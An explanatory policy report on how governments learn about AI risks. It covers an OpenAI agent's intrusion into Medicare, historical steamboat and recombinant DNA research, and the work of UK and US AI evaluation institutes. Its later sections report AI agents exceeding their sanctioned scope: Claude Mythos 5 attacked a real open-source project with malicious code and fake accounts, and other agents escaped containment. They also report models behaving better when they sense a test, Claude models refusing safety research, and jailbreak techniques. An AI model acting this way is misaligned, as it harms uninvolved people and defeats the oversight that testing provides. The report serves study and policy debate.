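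Nobody at the portal noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had logged the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email.

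SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public about two weeks after the email. By then, more than three months had passed since the incident. Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI then took 29 days to send the email, nearly twice the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but SB 53 would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt.

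This report did rather well on the four tests for usable knowledge. It was new to the government, OpenAI offered evidence, and officials confirmed the weakness themselves. It also led to a decision on 10 November, when the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and proposed a new regulator for frontier AI companies. Because OpenAI reported voluntarily, the case is some evidence that companies will disclose embarrassing incidents without a legal duty. However, OpenAI may have calculated that someone would find out anyway, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in.

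Australia proposed requiring companies to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not said how large they would be or set a date for the bill.

The review covered reporting in more detail than the six duties did. It asked the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of "misaligned behaviour", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation does not yet create a duty. If Australia creates one, companies would have to report some near misses, which California mostly does not require.

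The threshold for reporting would be hard to set. Models disobey instructions in small ways all the time, and if one run in a million went wrong, a review of two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports. Australia could limit the reporting duty to cases where a model got past a security barrier or acted on someone else's system. That rule would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions.

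Officials would also have to avoid punishing the companies that look hardest for incidents. KQED found that, as of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, not searched their logs, or not disclosed what they found. A regulator could narrow down the explanation by requiring every developer to report how many agent runs it carried out, how many it reviewed and by what method. Officials could then compare the number of incidents with the number of runs, and distinguish companies that found nothing from those that never checked. OpenAI evidently already has a rough count of its runs.

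## What did government research on steam boilers and recombinant DNA change?

By the late 1820s, American newspapers had described many steamboat boiler explosions in gruesome detail, but nobody could say with confidence what caused them. The US government could not get the answer from steamboat owners, so it paid for experiments. It paid for experiments again in the 1970s, when biologists worried that a new way of combining genes might create dangerous germs. The boiler experiments helped bring in strict safety rules, though only after sixteen years, while the genetic experiments helped loosen rules that were only a few years old.

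### Why boilers exploded

A typical boiler on the western rivers was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long, partly filled with water. Hot gases from the fire passed through two large pipes inside it, called flues, and the water had to cover the flues to stop them from overheating.

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he began by asking the industry for information. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that owners and officers refused to help the Treasury's two investigators, saying explosions were none of the government's business. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes a captain in New York harbour who was always absent or indisposed when a customs surveyor visited. Many of the questionnaires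 that steamboat crews returned were incomplete.

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had opened its own inquiry that spring. It had no money for experiments and also planned to send out questionnaires. In August Ingham read about the inquiry in a newspaper and offered to pay for tests. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of physics and chemistry, put the cost at about $1,500. Historians generally consider Ingham's funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

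Bache's team built a large iron boiler and a smaller glass one that let them watch the water and steam. They also blew up boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how much force boiler metals could withstand at high temperatures.

The tests disproved several popular theories about why boilers exploded. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into oxygen and hydrogen and cause a hydrogen explosion, as some people thought. Pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and the more water the team injected, the further the pressure fell. Others had expected the water to flash into more steam at enormous pressure. The team also made a boiler explode in the quarry by raising the pressure slowly, although Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could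 burst one.

Low water turned out to be dangerous. Crews kept their fires burning at landings, but the pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when it did. The water level then fell and exposed the flues, which overheated and weakened. Hot iron, unlike hot steam, holds enough heat to boil a lot of water. Johnson calculated that if water washed back over red-hot iron, the pressure in a typical boiler could reach 906 pounds per square inch (psi), about eight times the limit that Congress later set.

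Bache also distrusted the safety valve, which opens when steam lifts it against a weight. He feared that opening one by hand when the water was low might throw foaming water onto hot metal. He was more interested in fusible alloy, a metal mixture that melts at a chosen temperature. French law already required plates of it, which melted and let the steam out if a boiler overheated. But the team found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy and make it unreliable. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube that protected it from the pressure.

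The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on boiler materials in 1837. It recommended regular inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

### A weak law, then a detailed one

The U.S. Senate passed a steamboat bill early in 1838, but the House did nothing until April, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law that July. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but set no testing method or safety standard. The owner called in the inspector and paid the $5 fee, so an inspector who failed many boats risked losing business.

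The law relied mainly on punishment after an explosion. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The law also required crews to open the safety valve whenever they stopped, which was hard to reconcile with Bache's warning. A document printed for the U.S. Congress soon afterwards reported 41 accidents on western waters in 1839 and concluded that the law fell far short of protecting the public.

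In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a law that dealt with most of the dangers the Institute had studied:

- **Pressure.** Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack in this test instead of exploding, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops. The law limited the working pressure of a standard new boiler to 110 psi.
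- **Low water.** Pumps had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, whether or not the boat was moving. Boilers also had to carry fusible alloy.
- **Weak metal.** Manufacturers had to stamp iron plates with their name and the quality of the iron.
- **Tampering.** Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.
- **Incompetent crews.** Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which they had to renew every year. They could lose it if they failed to tell inspectors about a serious accident.

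Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president and paid by the Treasury, oversaw the local inspectors and met at least once a year to agree on rules.

### Why it took sixteen years

Some of the delay was political. Many Democrats thought that regulation violated property rights, and Congress had never passed a law to make a private industry safer. Boat owners did not want to start the process. Experts also kept disagreeing in public, which gave lawmakers a reason to wait.

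The research also reached few of the people who needed it. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that the Institute's report appeared only in its own journal and in 500 separate copies. People were still arguing in the 1840s about questions that Bache's team had answered. In 1849 the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, published 10,000 copies of long extracts from the report, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as a turning point in public understanding.

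The 1838 law made matters worse by leaving nobody in charge. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and no office was responsible for comparing their results or proposing a better test. By 1852 western owners had also changed their minds and wanted the government to pay for inspections and license engineers. Licensing protected careful owners from rivals who cut costs by hiring unqualified men.

### Did the 1852 law save lives?

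Langlois and colleagues estimated yearly explosions, deaths and the distance people travelled on the western rivers. The table groups their estimates into eight-year periods. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–36 | 49 | about 450 | 24 | 217 |
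| 1837–44 | 74 | 777 | 12 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The death rate fell by 72% between the last two periods. But travel had already been getting safer for decades, even as the number of deaths rose as traffic grew. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect.

One estimate of the 1852 law's effect projects the earlier trend forward, which implies about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860. The law probably made boats safer sooner, but on this projection much of the gap would have closed without it.

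Even this may overstate the law's effect. Just before 1852, many boats had fitted pumps that kept working while the boat was docked, and boilermakers had begun to use stronger wrought-iron ends and clearer glass water gauges. Between 1840 and 1860, the share of boats with a single owner also rose from 17% to 27%, and such owners had more reason to train and supervise their crews. Congress also acted after several bad years, when some improvement was likely anyway. But when Langlois and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the law had begun in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, so the sharp drop does seem to date from about 1852.

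Claims made at the time were much less careful. In 1853 a promoter of the law wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months, while more than 500 people had been killed in the same months of 1852. Langlois and colleagues count 238 deaths from explosions there in all of 1852, so the promoter may have included other kinds of accident.

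The law's fusible alloy requirement worked badly. To meet it, the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which inventor Cadwallader Evans had developed from Bache's ideas. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried one. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and complained that the alloy was defective. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with one, but the guards had fallen out of use by the early 1860s. Although the laboratory work behind them was careful, the Treasury had not won over the people who had to work with them.

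### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by using an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another, often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium can carry. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene. Biologists mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object that these bacteria grow in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would use DNA from animal viruses. The group had no evidence that either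 kind of experiment had harmed anyone.

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists had stopped. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, explains that this was hard because those experiments were the ones that could show whether the danger was real. Later in 1975 Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, so he had a stake in how events turned out.

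Participants agreed to let most work go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* lists this matching as one of the two basic principles the meeting adopted. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged colleagues to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In the final vote, on the last day, only four or five people voted against the plan, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal. An NIH advisory committee adopted the plan the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

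A group called Science for the People, which included some molecular biologists, had sent the meeting's participants an open letter arguing that scientists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar plan. They set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened host. They also banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, so it did not need a new law. Private companies did not have to comply, though many volunteered information about their work.

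### Testing the worst case

NIH then paid for research on the risks, including some on K-12 itself, which had been grown in laboratories for about fifty years. In 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence, and they concluded that K-12 could not easily become an epidemic germ.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH designed the best-known experiment to test a worst case. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a tiny dose leaves antibodies in the blood. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. If the bacteria could pass a working virus to an animal, these mice should have been infected.

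None of the mice given the bacteria became infected. Viral DNA that the team had cut free from the plasmid did infect mice, which confirmed that the DNA still worked. The team also put the DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this modified virus could infect mice with polyoma if it carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. The team published the results in *Science* in March 1979.

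By then NIH had already relaxed its rules once, in December 1978, so the published results cannot have prompted that change, though officials may have known of early findings. NIH relied more on the Falmouth review and on a meeting of virus specialists at Ascot, in England. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025) reports that NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations with few changes. The new guidelines also shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. Basic research had helped the case for relaxing the rules, because biologists discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which meant that bacteria were less likely to make an animal protein by accident.

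NIH kept revising the guidelines about every three months. In 1980 it allowed most experiments with K-12 in laboratories at the lowest security level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. The polyoma results probably mattered more to these later steps.

### What the mice could not show

The polyoma experiment tested one virus in one weakened strain of bacteria. It provided little evidence about bacteria that make a toxin or a hormone, or about other hosts. It did not address what would happen if recombinant organisms spread outdoors, which became the main question once companies wanted to plant modified crops. A negative result also can't rule out a low rate of infection. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

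Some critics thought that NIH had chosen the experiments to give a reassuring answer. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another admitted that tests with known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but would go in the wrong direction politically. Grist also reports a claim by the historian Susan Wright that some test animals developed tumours and that these results never appeared in a major journal. That charge seems overstated, because Rowe and Martin's team reported in *Science* in September 1979 that some recombinant DNA caused tumours in hamsters. But the transcript is damaging to NIH, which also went well beyond what the tests had shown when it called the research "perfectly safe" at a press conference.

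### What made the research useful

Both groups of researchers turned a vague fear into a question that an experiment could answer. Bache's team tested whether water injected into hot steam raised the pressure, and Rowe and Martin tested whether bacteria would give mice polyoma. These experiments could not show whether steamboats were too dangerous or whether genetic engineering was safe in general, but officials may treat such narrow answers as if they settled the larger questions.

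In both cases the experimenters were independent of the businesses that rules would affect, but they had other interests. The Franklin Institute's committee included manufacturers of engines, and Bache had a safety device of his own to promote. Rowe and Martin worked for the agency that wrote the guidelines and funded the research those guidelines restricted. Publication was a partial safeguard, because critics could use the team's data on injected mice and hamsters to challenge the official summary. Publishing the boiler report was not enough until someone sent it to the people who ran boilers.

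The two cases differed most clearly in who had to act on the results. NIH had a standing committee that could change its recombinant DNA guidelines within months. Steamboat safety had no such body until 1852, and Congress wrote that year's pressure limits into the statute, so only another act could change them. By the four tests for usable knowledge, the boiler research was new and reliable in 1836, but most of it did not shape a decision until 1852. It was still correct because the properties of iron and steam had not changed. Governments that test AI models cannot wait that long, since developers replace the models within months.

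## What have government AI evaluation institutes found out?

Some governments have set up permanent evaluation institutes to keep up with new AI models. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both employ machine-learning researchers alongside specialists in subjects such as hacking and biology. Neither can order a company to hand over a model or block its release.

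### What an institute does with a model

How much an institute can learn depends on what the developer gives it.

| Access | What testers get | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | The model that customers use, often with higher limits on use | How well the safeguards hold up |
| Version without safeguards | The model without the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests | What the model could do for a determined attacker |
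| Reasoning and safeguard details | The model's written reasoning, and how its filters choose what to block | Why the model did something, and where the filters are weak |
| Weights | The model itself, to run on government computers | Almost anything, without the company seeing the tests |

A **capability test** measures what a model can do when it tries. For hacking, institutes use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer, so scoring is quick and hard to dispute. Institutes also build cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Biology is harder to test, because having the model produce a real germ would be dangerous. Researchers can instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In late 2026 the American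 institute published draft guidance on measuring uplift, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

A **safeguard test** measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the version of a model the public will use. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. They most want to find universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any dangerous question. In an **alignment test**, researchers give the model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does.

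The institute then tells the developer what it found, ideally before release. The developer can fix any problems, delay the model or release it anyway. It also decides what to say about the results in its model card, which some companies call a system card.

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of this process in September 2025. It had given the American institute early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. After the launch, the institute found two flaws that would have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the customer on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

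### What a developer can keep back

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer chooses which version to share, when to share it and for how long. Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing it to the public, according to Time magazine. A developer can also withhold the version without safeguards, or never mention a model that only its own staff use. If it shares a model a few days before launch, testers may find a serious problem too late to fix it.

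Voluntary access also gives institutes a reason to be tactful. A company that dislikes what an institute publishes can give it less access to its next model, and the institute has no legal power to demand more.

The exception is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can test one without the developer's permission, but only after its release.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

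The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff.

Its best-known results are about hacking. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the institute's test of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.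 Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparing models. The cyber range is also easier to attack than most real targets because it has no defenders.

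The published test gave governments and companies evidence about the danger of Mythos Preview from a source other than Anthropic, which sells the model. The test cannot have prompted Anthropic to limit the model to selected organisations, because the company had already done so.

UK AISI has found that safeguards are getting harder to bypass but can still be bypassed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. Two months later the institute published a technique that it says finds such jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

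These safeguards matter less if people can download an equally capable model without them. UK AISI therefore compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models on short hacking tasks and simulated networks. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap had narrowed during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the measurements are the institute's. In October 2026 the institute also tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data would protect open-weight biology models. It found that this worked but that further training might undo it.

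Some of the institute's findings are harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models, one of them not yet released, often refused to help with the safety research. Such refusals would be a problem for a company that relied on the model for safety work, even without sabotage. In December 2026 the institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder for people to monitor.

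Most of the decisions these findings have clearly influenced were made by developers. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But Britain has no law on frontier models, so the findings have not yet shaped a binding rule.

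### The test that attacked a real software project

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). They traced the traffic to AI agents in a routine hacking test.

The agents were supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also connected them to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack did no real-world harm.

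Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs with the model. Other models also took unsanctioned actions. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models, including one from OpenAI, and found unsanctioned behaviour in 19.

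The institute safely recreated the situation to test whether the model had attacked because it thought the exercise was a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common.

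Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Most alignment tests take place in simulations, so a developer could otherwise dismiss any alarming result as play-acting. Someone who monitors a model by reading only its reasoning may also accept a bad excuse.

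Anthropic largely agreed that its model was at fault. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed weak operational security, as well as its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The post also covers three earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems from another company's test environment. In its October assessment, Anthropic called the fake accounts and related conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

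Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the newer models might behave worse in real use than in tests.

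The institute published its first report a week after detecting the problem. It stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests and, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), has since strengthened its containment and monitoring. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can cause harm in research settings even when nobody misuses them.

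This accidental finding was one of the institute's most successful by the four tests for usable knowledge. It also showed that government testers can create the danger they are looking for. A government that tests models without safeguards needs containment at least as good as the developers', some of which failed in summer 2026.

### America's institute and its three names

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, under President Biden's 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute and published the results of both tests that year.

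In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its stated priorities shifted from safety towards innovation and national security, but it kept testing models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. It had published only a handful of them, and those from its time as CAISI were mostly of Chinese models.

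By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

#### How far behind is DeepSeek?

A government test can add to a company's account of its own model. DeepSeek's figures suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind.

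CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had chosen its overall set of benchmarks beforehand so that it could not pick them to suit the result. The questions in two of the nine had not been public. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek's developers may have chosen benchmarks that flattered the model, or its training data may have included some of the public questions. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

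To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek would succeed half the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above the task's difficulty, so its chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.15)), or about 93%. The centre then worked out when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. This gives officials a single figure for the time gap, but it depends on which benchmarks they include and how they weight the fields. A country could be eight months behind on average but much closer in hacking.

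#### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July.

One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models took full control of the software in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

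Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their hacking tests. Their overall estimate for the model was therefore based on one benchmark and was less certain than their estimates for other models. It still served as a warning to defenders about a model that nobody could withdraw once its weights were public.

#### Little influence on the biggest decisions

In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, its results had little effect. The decision resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

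The centre also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, and a government loan raises that to about $15 million for 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 covers testing.

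- **Classified benchmarks.** Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
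- **Voluntary access.** Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so they may end well before the public release. The government also helps to choose the partners.
- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

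The order covers only hacking ability, so a model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon without being covered. The order also provides no public definition of a covered model and no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to join, the definition is narrow, or the review period is too short.

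Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that they had finished on time, according to a White House official, and were discussing the next steps. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, what the tests involve or which companies have agreed to take part.

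### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. CAISI could still test models and share its results within government. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid concern that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

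The centre still published some work during the pause. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026) and the Kimi K3 results six days later. NIST's list of publications also includes a later item on GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese. In October the centre helped to write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

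The administration's AI plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked why the latest evaluations no longer covered this (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In November, when the centre still had no permanent director, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally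 to a White House office.

Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre had little influence when it was further from the president, and the British institute benefits from having a senior official who advises the prime minister. But the British institute publishes much of its work, which makes it harder for a minister to suppress an unwelcome result.

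### Should test results be secret?

Classified testing lets the NSA evaluate a model on attack methods that it would never reveal to an ordinary laboratory. Developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen, so the scores are harder to inflate. Companies may also share more if they trust officials to keep it secret. A few officials could therefore learn more about hacking from the new process than CAISI could have told them.

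Legislators would learn less if the results were classified. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they cannot repeat the details in public debate, and many of their staff lack the clearance to attend. Congress is considering bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and members may have to vote on them without being able to discuss the best evidence publicly. State officials are worse off, since California is rewriting its AI law with no right to see the federal results.

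Researchers would lose the chance to find mistakes. Under the order, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would improve the tests without revealing them, but legislators and the public still could not check official claims against the data the way critics of recombinant DNA research could.

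The security argument for secrecy is serious. A detailed report might describe an unfixed weakness or show attackers how to get the most out of a model. Even a table of scores helps criminals choose which model to use or steal. In a letter released by his office, Republican Senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role and acknowledged the threat from foreign adversaries, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His reason was that CAISI's work helps American developers and alerts businesses to unsafe Chinese models.

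This argument justifies hiding test questions, attack methods and unfixed weaknesses. It is much less convincing for overall results. The British institute published Mythos Preview's hacking scores, and developers publish similar figures. The Americans also went on publishing scores for Chinese open-weight models. If scores were dangerous in themselves, these would be the first to withhold, because open-weight models are the easiest for criminals to use: anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

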